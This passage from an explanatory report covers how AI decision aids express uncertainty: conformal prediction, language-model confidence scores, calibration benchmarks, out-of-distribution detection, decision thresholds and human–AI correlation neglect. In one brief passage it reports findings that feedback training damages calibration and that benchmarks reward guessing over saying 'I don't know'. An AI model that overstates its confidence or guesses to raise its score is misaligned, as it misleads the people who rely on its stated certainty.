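For the blurred picture, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. For the rare vehicle, it is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 bits, so about half the uncertainty comes from gaps in what the networks learned. A screen that shows only the average would hide this distinction.

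Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the de facto gold standard for neural networks. But an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and its advantage narrows once developers calibrate the members properly. Some versions reduce the computation by having members share most of their parameters. In one such design, the members were nearly identical, which left little room for their predictions to differ.

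Even fully separate networks usually learn from the same data. If every tank in the training pictures had desert paint, all the networks might label a green tank a truck, and their agreement would look like certainty.

### Prediction sets

Instead of one label with a probability, a system can display a prediction set, a list of labels built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. The standard method is split conformal prediction. For a 10% error rate and 99 calibration cases, it works like this:

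1. Developers set aside 99 labelled pictures that the network did not train on.
2. For each picture, they compute how badly the true label fits the network's output. A common score is 1 minus the probability of the true label, so a true label at 84% scores 0.16.
3. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For each new picture, the system lists every label that scores 0.80 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 20%.

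The rescaled probabilities of 63% for truck, 23% for bus and 14% for tank would give the list "truck or bus". In general, the threshold's position is (number of cases + 1) × (1 − error rate), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The method guarantees that the list will contain the true label with a probability of at least 90%. To see why, add the new picture's score for its true label to the 99 old scores. If the new picture is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to be the smallest of the 100, the second smallest, and so on. It has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in exactly those cases it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old scores. The list then includes the true label. (Ties between scores can only raise the probability.)

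This argument holds even if the network is inaccurate. A bad network gives many true labels a low probability, which raises the threshold and makes the lists longer. A list of all three labels always contains the true one, but the commander learns nothing from it.

The argument requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling all 100 would not change the probability of seeing them in that order. If the developers collected the 99 pictures in summer and the convoy is driving through snow, the new score may tend to be larger than the old ones. The 90% guarantee then no longer applies, and users could not tell this from the list.

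Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over cases. Suppose 80% of pictures are taken in daylight and 20% at night, and the lists contain the true label for 96% of the daylight pictures but only 66% of the night ones. The overall rate is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 66% = 90%, as promised, but a commander who drives only at night would be wrong to expect 90%. Developers could get a guarantee for night by calibrating separately on 99 night pictures, but they could not do this for every possible circumstance. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), coverage for each individual case is impossible to guarantee for arbitrary continuous distributions.

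The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With one set of 99 pictures, the long-run rate might be 87% or 93%, since the rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. More calibration pictures would bring it closer to 90%.

### Confidence figures for language models

A language model writes free text instead of picking from a short list, which makes it harder to say what a confidence figure refers to. Since the model computes a probability for each piece of text it writes, developers can display those. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, did so for answers to medical questions. Many words consist of several pieces, so they averaged the logarithms of the pieces' probabilities and calculated:

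uncertainty of a word = 1 − e^(average log probability)

If a word's three pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the average of their logarithms is −0.34 and the word's uncertainty is about 29%. The screen marked uncertain words in darker red.

Multiplying the probabilities of each piece of an answer gives a figure for the whole answer, but this penalises length. Ten pieces at 95% each give 60%, and a hundred give 0.6%. Researchers often correct for this by taking the *n*th root of the product for an answer of *n* pieces, which gives 95% in both cases. A deeper problem is that these are probabilities of wording. Probability is divided between "Go north" and "take the northern road" even though they mean the same thing, and a popular misconception can be very probable text. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that companies often restrict access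 to these probabilities.

A simpler method is to prompt the model to state its confidence as a number. Villavicencio and colleagues did this for whole answers and also for separate steps of the reasoning. It works with any chatbot, but the number is just more generated text, and a differently worded prompt can change it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's word probabilities may be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. An operator who sees "80%" would need to know which of them it is. (Models also express doubt in phrases such as "I'm not sure", and how people react to these is a separate question.)

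Developers can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Suppose a model answers "take the northern road" five times, "go north" twice and "go south" three times. Counting identical wording gives 50% agreement, and counting meaning gives 70%. To group answers by meaning, researchers use a second model to check whether each answer implies the other. The entropy of the resulting groups is called semantic entropy. Here it is:

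−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) converts such entropy values into a confidence figure that is 1 when the entropy is zero and falls toward 0 as it grows. One such formula, e^(−entropy), gives 54% here. The same ten answers have now produced figures of 50%, 70% and 54%, none of which measures how often the system is right. The figures need recalibration on questions with known answers before anyone can read them as probabilities.

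Comparing repeated answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Combining methods may help a little. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) compares methods that include a hybrid of word probabilities and agreement between answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that better prompts alone don't consistently remove overconfidence, but that combining repeated sampling with stated confidence can help. Gillis and Trappenberg are more sceptical, and describe most of these scores as heuristics with no guarantee that holds when the model, prompt or subject changes.

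### How well calibrated current models are

The companies that build language models publish little about how well calibrated their models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they describe this as an illustration rather than a complete survey. They add that good calibration can't be assumed, because training on human feedback tends to damage it even when answers become more accurate, and because most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

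Independent tests give very different results depending on the questions. ConfidenceBench has 200 multiple-choice questions, which its creators wrote and keep private. Some require careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and others are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The team asked 15 models for an answer and a probability, three times per question. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard reasoning setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The next lowest error after GPT-5's was 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, which is too close to rank the two. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had an error of 0.053.

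Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 83%, but five others had a lower calibration error. Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%, though all five were right more than half the time. A model's age was no guide either, since Flash-Lite was one of the newer models.

Calibration errors were far larger on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. In August 2025 its leaderboard listed errors from 34 to 89 percentage points, for models that answered between 3% and 25% of the questions correctly. The leaderboard uses a variant of the measure that gives large gaps more weight. The most accurate model, which was GPT-5 according to the scores in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, had an error of 50 points.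 The same source reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview has since answered 38% of the questions correctly.

These errors probably exaggerate how overconfident the models are in ordinary use. Scale AI accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it or, on multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. Even a perfectly calibrated system would look overconfident if tested mainly on questions that similar systems get wrong.

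A more recent test concerns a model's forecast of its own success. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After the team removed unclear entries and ones that already had solutions, 87 remained. The model then tried to settle them:

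| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 (0%) |

expected calibration error = (42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 ≈ 0.513

The model's estimates of its chance of success averaged 61.7%, but it settled 10.3% of the problems. Nine new results in research mathematics are impressive, but someone relying on those estimates would have expected about 54.

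The figures were still somewhat useful for ranking. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures with a stated chance of at least 75% (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). This is weak evidence, because there were only nine successes and several came from closely related problems.

If a model's estimates are partly noise, a list of every problem it rates above 50% will include many that it happened to overrate. The error might well be smaller on conjectures that a mathematician chose. But operators also tend to act on the options that a system rates most highly, and those options may be overrated for the same reason.

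Calibration errors were about 0.07 in one test and 0.51 in another, so it makes little sense to call a language model well or badly calibrated in general. A hospital that wants to display confidence figures would have to check them on its own patients' cases.

### Unfamiliar inputs

All of these checks assume that the next case resembles those in the calibration data. A detector for unfamiliar inputs tests part of that assumption, and so estimates context uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg describe several designs. A common one measures how far the numbers that a network computes internally for a picture are from those it computes for the training pictures. The system displays a warning if the distance exceeds a chosen limit. Other detectors use disagreement within an ensemble, or flag any picture whose top probability is low.

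The low-probability test often fails because a classifier can be very confident about things unlike anything in its training data. Take a simple one that tells cars from trucks by length alone:

score = 2 × (length in metres − 6)

probability of "truck" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A classifier that tells cars from trucks by length works well for the vehicles it was built for. It gives a 4-metre car a 2% probability of being a truck, and an 8-metre truck 98%. But if the camera measures a fallen tree 12 metres long, the classifier gives it a score of 12, which converts to a 99.999% probability of being a truck. The classifier has only learned that longer objects are more likely to be trucks, so its confidence keeps rising with length even where it had no training examples. Temperature scaling barely helps, since halving the score still gives 99.8%. A distance-based detector would flag the tree,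 because 12 metres is far from every length in the training data.

*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical military case in which an enemy paints its vehicles in a new camouflage pattern. A good classifier would output high epistemic uncertainty because none of its training images look like that, so the analyst would know not to trust the label.

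But their scenario also contains a vehicle that such a detector would miss. The classifier has learned to tell vehicle types apart by their camouflage, and the enemy uses the same patterns on different types. A vehicle with a familiar pattern looks just like the training data, so the classifier gives the wrong label with high confidence and the detector gives no warning. The analyst notices the error only because the system also highlights which part of the picture the label depended on.

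Warnings can also be false. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 pictures are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the familiar ones. That adds about 50 false warnings, so only 9 of about 59 warnings are genuine. Even a genuine warning doesn't mean that the label is wrong, because a tank under snow may still be recognisable. A detector is limited to the data it receives, so if an ally captures the tanks and keeps the old paint, it can't detect the change from the pictures.

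### From a label to its consequences

Even with correct labels and good calibration, the commander still faces outcome uncertainty. Tomsett and colleagues observe that an analyst who receives vehicle labels usually wants to know how great the threat is, and a classifier trained only on pictures has no information about that.

Suppose the camera's figures of 63% for truck, 23% for bus and 14% for tank are perfectly calibrated. In one valley, a tank attacks a passing convoy 60% of the time, and there is a 1% chance of an attack if the vehicle is a truck or a bus. The probability of an attack is:

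0.14 × 0.60 + 0.86 × 0.01 ≈ 0.093

or about 9%. In a second valley, most of the tanks are abandoned wrecks and the chance of an attack near one is only 2%. The same calculation gives about 1%. The screen displays "truck, 63%" in both valleys.

The prediction set has the same problem, because the method treats all missed labels alike. At the 90% level it listed "truck or bus" and left out the tank, which accounts for nine tenths of the danger in the first valley. The commander could lose the convoy by missing a tank.

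To estimate the chance of an attack, developers would need records of what happened to convoys that drove past each kind of vehicle. Such records may be scarce, since commanders who recognise a tank usually turn back. Developers would also have to check the calibration of that estimate separately.

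## When a statement of uncertainty can improve a decision

Suppose the commander received a calibrated probability of attack and understood it perfectly. It would improve the decision only if it sometimes led the commander to act differently, such as by turning back. The probability at which turning back makes sense depends on how harmful it would be to turn back needlessly and how harmful it would be to continue and be attacked.

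### The action threshold

Turning back when there was no threat is a false alarm, and driving into an attack is a miss. If correct choices cost nothing and the probability of an attack is *p*, the average costs are:

turning back: (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

driving on: *p* × cost of a miss

Turning back is therefore cheaper when:

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

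If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the commander should turn back when the chance of an attack is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The chance in the first valley was about 9%, slightly below the threshold, so the commander should drive on. If a miss were 19 times as bad, the threshold would be 5% and the commander should turn back.

The same rule is well known in medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer used it to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their formula:

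threshold = 1 / (1 + benefit / harm)

Here the benefit is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and the harm is how much worse off a healthy patient is with it. This version allows for losses even when the choice is correct. If turning back means a loss of 1 for the convoy even when a tank is waiting, and an attack means a loss of 9, the benefit of turning back is only 8 and the threshold rises to 1/9, or 11%.

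Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the losses. For example, if *p* is the chance of an attack that destroys the convoy, the commander shouldn't also reduce the loss assigned to a miss because some attacks fail.

Few people can say offhand how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, but the formula also gives that ratio if they can name the lowest risk at which they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

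### What a yes-or-no alarm leaves out

Suppose the aid displays these calibrated figures on 100 trips:

| Chance of attack | Trips | Attacks if the convoy drives on |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 |
| 20% | 30 | 6 |
| 2% | 50 | 1 |

A commander with a 10% threshold turns back on the first 50 trips. This leads to 32 false alarms and 1 miss. If a miss counts as much as 9 false alarms, the total is 32 + 9 = 41.

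Now suppose the aid shows only "threat" when the chance of attack is above 50%, and "no threat" otherwise. The commander turns back 20 times, with 8 false alarms and 7 misses, and the cost rises to 8 + 63 = 71. Even a rational commander can't do better with this display. When it shows "no threat", the average chance of attack is 7 in 80, or just under 9%, so driving on is still the right response, although it is the wrong one on 30 of those trips.

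Without any aid, the best policy would be to turn back every time, for a loss of 81. The probabilities therefore reduce the loss by 40, and the alarm reduces it by 10. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information in this way, as the largest reduction in expected loss that someone could achieve by using it.

Lowering the alarm's cutoff to 10% would serve this commander as well as the probabilities do. But it would be useless to the commander of an empty convoy, for whom a miss is no worse than a false alarm. Only 18 of the 50 alarms would be genuine, so this second commander should ignore them all and accept 19 misses. With the probabilities, they would make only 15 mistakes. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that different patients and clinicians can also have different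 thresholds. Users who see a probability can each apply their own threshold, which an alarm with one built-in cutoff doesn't allow.

More informative figures do not always lead to better decisions. If the aid could split the 60% group into trips at 80% and trips at 40%, its Brier score would improve, but a commander with a 10% threshold would still turn back on all of them. For this reason *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* recommends a different measure, net benefit, which depends on the threshold *t*:

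net benefit = (true alarms / cases) − (false alarms / cases) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

At a 10% threshold, each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a true one. Acting on the probabilities gives a net benefit of 0.18 − 0.32/9 = 0.144, compared with 0.111 for the alarm that sounds above 50% and 0.100 for turning back every time.

### What the operator has to add

In these examples the commander had information that the aid lacked about how harmful each mistake would be. When both mistakes are equally harmful and the operator can only follow or reject the advice, a statement of uncertainty can improve the decision only if the operator has information about the case itself that the aid lacks.

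Suppose an aid gives advice in 100 cases. It displays a high confidence figure in 60 cases and is right in 57 of them. It displays a low figure in the other 40 and is right in 23, so it is right in 80 cases overall. If an operator takes over the 40 low-confidence cases and gets 28 right, the total rises to 85, but if the operator gets 22 right, it falls to 79.

The operator has to get more than 23 of those 40 cases (57.5%) right. Their accuracy over all 100 cases doesn't show whether they can, because the cases that are hard for the aid may be hard for people too. If a picture is blurred, the commander can't see the vehicle any better than the software can. This may be one reason confidence figures have often failed to raise accuracy in experiments.

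An operator with only a little extra knowledge can still use a statement of uncertainty. Suppose a scout has reported on a typical 10 of 40 low-confidence cases and is always right. The aid would get about 6 of these 10 right, so a commander who overrides it only where the scout disagrees gets about 4 more right, without having to be more accurate than the aid on the other 30.

The decision-theoretic framework of Guo, Wu and colleagues separates two ways of falling short of the best possible result, which are following the aid the wrong number of times and following it in the wrong cases. Suppose an operator is right in 70% of every kind of case and could get 85 of 100 decisions right by taking over the best 40 cases to handle without the aid. If the operator always follows the aid, 80 decisions are right, and the loss of 5 comes from following it too often. If the operator instead takes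 over 40 cases at random, the expected total is 0.6 × 80 + 28 = 76. The operator then follows the aid the right number of times but loses 9 correct decisions by following it in the wrong cases.

Even with perfect use of the advice, the gain may be small. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best result that a person could achieve by combining their own observation with an aid's yes-or-no alarm. They assumed that the person and the aid make independent errors. If a threat is present half the time and both mistakes cost the same, their results convert to these accuracies:

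| Person alone | Aid alone | Best with an alarm | Best with a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 60% | 70.5% | 71% |
| 69% | 69% | 74% | 76% |
| 69% | 84% | 85% | 87% |

Combining the judgments of a person and an aid improves most on the better of the two when they are about equally good. When one is much better, the other adds little, and giving the aid the wrong weight can easily eliminate the gain.

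GlobeNewswire's *Humans and AI* (2024) summarises a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This shortfall was typical of decision tasks, while these combinations often did better at creative tasks.

### Counting the same evidence twice

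Suppose the commander reads a sensor and puts the odds that the road is clear at 4 to 1, or 80%. The aid also displays 80%. If both started from even odds and used independent evidence, the commander could multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the aid used the same sensor reading, its figure adds no information and the odds are still 4 to 1.

Treating the two 80% figures as independent when they are not is called correlation neglect. Here it changes the decision, because a commander who turns back when the chance of attack exceeds 10% should turn back at 20% but would drive on at 6%. Both 80% figures may be perfectly calibrated, so better calibration would not prevent the mistake. To avoid it, the commander needs to know what data the aid used.

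Correlation neglect can also lead users to give other evidence too little weight. Suppose a scout's report gives odds of 6 to 1 against the road being clear, and one sensor reading shortens them to 6 to 4 against. If the aid leads the commander to count that reading twice, the odds become 16 to 6 in favour, and the commander would have made a better decision without the aid.

Two weak signals can be worth much more together than apart if they are independent. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease that neither a doctor nor an AI system can establish well enough alone to justify treatment. Suppose 1% of patients have the disease, doctors treat when its probability is above 10%, and the doctor's and the system's findings each multiply the odds by 4. Either finding alone raises the probability to about 4%, which is too low to treat, but together they raise it to 14%. If both findings come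 from the same blood test, however, the probability is still about 4%, and a doctor who multiplies the odds twice will treat patients who should not be treated.

People seem not to account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's. The economist Alex Moehring, who has studied radiologists and fact-checkers, said in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people make this mistake.

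### The MIT framework

In November 2026, MIT announced a mathematical framework that predicts when this mistake makes an AI assistant harmful. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a person who makes a yes-or-no decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The result depends on four things:

- how accurate the person and the AI each are
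- overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has
- awareness, how far the person allows for the overlap
- trust, the weight the person gives the AI as a fraction of the weight that a rational person would give it.

A fully rational person can never do worse on average by seeing the AI's recommendation, since they could always ignore it. Any harm in the model therefore comes from how people use it. Take someone who would be right 76% of the time alone, ignores the overlap completely and gives the AI full weight. Kong and colleagues' formulas then imply the following cutoffs for the AI's own accuracy:

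| Overlap | Best without the AI | Best together | Best to leave it to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | never | below 86% | above 86% |
| 50% | never | below 82% | above 82% |
| 90% | below 74% | 74–77% | above 77% |

At 90% overlap, improving a useless AI until it is right 65% of the time slightly lowers the person's accuracy, from 76% to 75%, because the person gives more and more weight to evidence they have already counted. The model's more practical lesson may be that when the person and the AI share most of their evidence, combining them hardly ever beats using the better one, as the narrow range in the last row shows.

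Trusting the AI less partly compensates for correlation neglect. If the person gives the AI half the weight, an AI with 90% overlap starts to help at 71% accuracy instead of 74%. But at 50% overlap, leaving the decision to the AI becomes the best choice at 80% accuracy instead of 82%, because the person makes less use of good advice.

Kong and colleagues applied the model to existing data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% in the 2,199 pairs of answers the team analysed. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Workers with Llama reached 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference too small to be meaningful.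 The team estimated that workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have.

The team then estimated how much accuracy might improve if workers adjusted their trust in the AI better. Whenever a worker's first answer differed from the AI's, a simulated rule chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points to 87.7% with GPT-4o but fell by 1.4 points with Llama.

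Infobae reported the 2.6 points as a test result, but nobody made decisions with adjusted trust. The rule used the AI's accuracy on each question, which operators rarely know. The team had measured it by running the AI up to 50 times per question and checking the answers. GPT-4o alone scored slightly higher than 87.7%. The workers probably beat the rule with Llama because they could read its answers and judge the reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers.

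The data give less support to the part of the framework about correlation neglect. The team's preferred estimates of overlap were only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so there was little shared evidence to count twice. Another method gave 48% and 37%, reversing the order. Estimates of workers' awareness ranged from about a third to complete, although the team could rule out total neglect. Kong and colleagues caution that results from online workers may not carry over to medicine or hiring.

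MIT's announcement *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) suggests that when a radiologist is likely to take the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis, the screen could display the model's uncertainty and prompt the radiologist to consult other sources. The prompt seems more useful than the uncertainty display, because another source can supply new evidence, whereas an uncertainty figure only describes evidence that the radiologist may already have.

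### Leaving some cases to a person

A system can abstain (give no recommendation and leave the case to a person) instead of showing a low confidence figure. In the 100-case example, the aid would abstain on the 40 low-confidence cases, and the total would again be 85 or 79, depending on the operator.

Abstention also takes up the operator's time. The aid is wrong in 42.5% of the low-confidence cases and the better operator is wrong in 30%, so that operator has to review eight cases, on average, to prevent one mistake. Referring these cases is worthwhile only if preventing that mistake is worth the time the eight reviews take.

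A system can better choose which cases to refer if it also estimates where the person is likely to do well. Suppose 20 of the 40 low-confidence pictures show vehicles in fog, where the aid gets 11 right and the operator 9. In the other 20, the aid gets 12 right and the operator 19. Referring only the second 20 raises the total to 57 + 11 + 19 = 87 and halves the operator's work. Researchers call methods that learn from data which cases to refer "learning to defer". Amin and colleagues point out that such methods pass on a case without sharing any of the system's information about it, and assume that people's way of deciding stays the same.

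Withholding information prevents the operator from counting it twice, but the operator also loses whatever was new in it. A commander who knows that the aid slightly favours "tank" could combine that with a scout's report. If the screen is blank, the commander has only the scout's report, and in a hurry might even take the blank screen to mean that there is no threat.

Designers can also decide when to give advice based on the person's weaknesses instead of the system's. Forbes India's *Designing AI that keeps human decision-makers in mind* describes a simulated hiring experiment by Spiess and McLaughlin in which participants made 25 decisions each. Those who received recommendations only where people were likely to be unsure or wrong made more accurate decisions than those who had an ordinary predictive algorithm or no algorithm. To build such a system, developers need records of what people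 decide without help, which may be hard to find once everyone uses the aid.

If an aid refers only its low-confidence cases to a person, that person can't catch the 3 mistakes among the 60 high-confidence cases. For example, a commander who looks only at referred pictures will never see a tank that the aid has labelled a truck with high confidence.

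## Experiments with forecasts and risk displays

A commander who knows the right action threshold still has to interpret the probability on the screen. Most experiments on how well people interpret probabilities come from weather and health research that predates current AI. These experiments, and all but the last one described below, concern outcome uncertainty, such as whether a road will freeze or a treatment will work. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025), a review of earlier reviews about communicating risk, found that most of those reviews concerned health and that North American and European studies were overrepresented.

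### Deciding whether to salt the roads

Some of the most detailed experiments come from the psychologist Susan Joslyn and her students at the University of Washington. For a thesis that Joslyn supervised, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) had students play the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 simulated winter nights, they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and chose whether to spend $1,000 salting the roads. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to 32°F (0°C) or below, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Players earned one real dollar for every $1,000 they finished with above what they would have had if they had salted every night.

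Salting needlessly wastes $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze costs $5,000 more than salting would have. The action threshold is therefore:

1,000 / (1,000 + 5,000) ≈ 16.7%

Each player saw one of four kinds of forecast. LeClerc compared the players' choices with the best policy, using the probability of a freeze each night rather than whether it froze, so that lucky gambles didn't count as good decisions.

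| Example of forecast | Average loss per night against the best policy | Trust in the forecasts (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| 35°F | $330 | 2.14 |
| 35°F, salting recommended | $293 | 2.21 |
| 35°F, 20% chance of freezing | $223 | 2.58 |
| 35°F, freezing on 20 out of 100 days like this | $205 | 2.82 |

Players who saw a probability in either form made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. Following the decision aid's recommendations every time would have done as well as the best policy, but players stopped following them after three nights on average. On the 60 nights with the more accurate forecasts, the aid recommended salting 42 times and the road froze on only 17 of those nights, so the advice may have seemed wasteful. In a second experiment, explaining the calculation behind the advice, or its long-run benefit, did not significantly improve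 decisions.

The figures in the table come from the 150 players who began with fairly accurate forecasts, with an average error of about 3°F. When the average error later doubled, everyone's decisions got worse, but less so among players who were shown probabilities. Another 134 players saw the inaccurate forecasts first. For them, probabilities made no significant difference to decisions or trust, even after the forecasts improved. This seriously limits the result, because the stated probabilities were calibrated throughout.

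Probabilities also made players more likely to skip salting when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, a range in which they should have salted. Those who saw a percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only a temperature. A 20% chance may have seemed too small to act on. Only 2 of the 155 players who saw probabilities described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty, and those who reported a percentage threshold for salting put it at about 31% on average.

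LeClerc then gave 170 students either a temperature alone or a temperature with a probability and a recommendation. The combination led to better decisions overall, but students who saw a percentage and a recommendation still failed to salt on 60% of the nights just above the threshold, compared with 55% for those who saw a temperature alone. LeClerc recommends the combination, but no group in that experiment saw a probability without a recommendation, so the results can't show how much the recommendation added.

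### Trust after false alarms

To test whether false alarms explained the distrust of advice, LeClerc ran a similar game with 60 nights and a $5,000 penalty, which raised the action threshold to 20%. For some players, the aid recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. It recommended salting on 45 nights, 29 of which had no freeze. For others, the cutoff was 30%, which reduced false alarms to 18 but increased freezes without a warning from 2 to 6.

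| What players saw | Average expected cost per night | Trust (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with a 20% cutoff | $1,050 | 2.42 |
| Advice with a 30% cutoff | $1,033 | 2.69 |
| Advice with a 20% cutoff, plus the probability | $991 | 2.83 |

The lowest possible cost with the 20% cutoff was $920. Raising the cutoff had no significant effect on decisions or trust. Adding the probability improved decisions and made players follow the advice more often, but the difference in trust between these two groups could have been due to chance. Across all the cutoffs that LeClerc tested, from 10% to 40%, players who also saw probabilities reported significantly higher trust (2.74 against 2.49, both below the middle of the scale).

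Players gave these ratings after 30 nights of mixed results, so the ratings don't show how trust changes immediately after a single false alarm. A probability could plausibly reduce the loss of trust after a false alarm, because someone who salts at a stated 25% should expect three out of four such nights to stay above freezing, whereas someone who sees only "salting recommended" may take each mild night as a mistake by the aid. Joslyn and LeClerc also wrote about this research in two journal articles, *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012) and *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015).

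### What later reviews found

Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, reviewed 327 studies. Nearly all of those that compared forecasts with and without probabilities found that probabilities led to better decisions, more trust or better understanding. They cited 15 studies for this, but at least eight share an author, Joslyn, so the evidence is less independent than 15 studies by separate teams would be. The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), concluded that probabilities generally improve decisions if forecasters present them appropriately. The Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* (2026) summarised 25 years of research and argued that public understanding should not be a barrier to using probabilities in forecasts.

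LeClerc's players were students with an average age of about 19, who may be more comfortable with percentages than most people. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, writes that the benefits do not depend on higher education.

The effect on trust is less consistent. *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations* cites some studies in which people put more trust in simple displays that left out uncertainty, and others in which showing uncertainty led to better-calibrated trust. Ripberger and colleagues report that vague disclaimers that nobody can know the future for sure may undermine trust without giving people anything to act on.

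### Percentages, frequencies and icon arrays

In the road-salting game, people made about equally good decisions whether they saw "20%" or "20 out of 100 days like this". The $18 difference in average losses was not statistically significant. But people can misread the two formats in different ways.

People can misunderstand what a percentage in a forecast refers to. Some take a 30% chance of rain to mean rain over 30% of the region or for 30% of the day. Ripberger and colleagues found several studies in which many people couldn't explain such a forecast correctly, although one study argued that the official explanation was partly to blame. When it offered "30% of simulations predict rain in the forecast area" as the correct option, the vast majority of participants chose it.

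Frequencies make the comparison group explicit, but they can make a risk feel larger by prompting people to imagine the individual cases. In 2000, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. 41% refused when they read in a report that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, compared with 21% when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so.

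Comparing a risk with its usual level can make it seem larger than it is. In materials for a road-salting experiment, LeClerc restated a 31% chance of extreme cold as odds "13.5 times greater" than on a typical winter night. Someone who saw only the second version might think the cold was almost certain. LeClerc cites medical research in which such comparisons led people to take more precautions, sometimes too many.

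An icon array shows a frequency as a grid of small figures, with the affected ones in a different colour. In 2009, Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer found that adding icon arrays to numbers helped people, including those with poor numeracy, understand how much a treatment reduced a risk. The arrays can mislead if they leave out the unaffected people. Suppose a drug reduces the number of strokes from 4 to 2 in every 1,000 patients. A picture of four figures beside two suggests a dramatic benefit, whereas two full grids would also show that 996 patients avoid a stroke without the drug and 998 with it.

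### Error bars and animated outcomes

An error bar is a line that shows a range around an estimate, but different error bars show quite different ranges. Suppose 100 past trips on the northern road took 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If travel times follow a bell curve, these are both 95% ranges:

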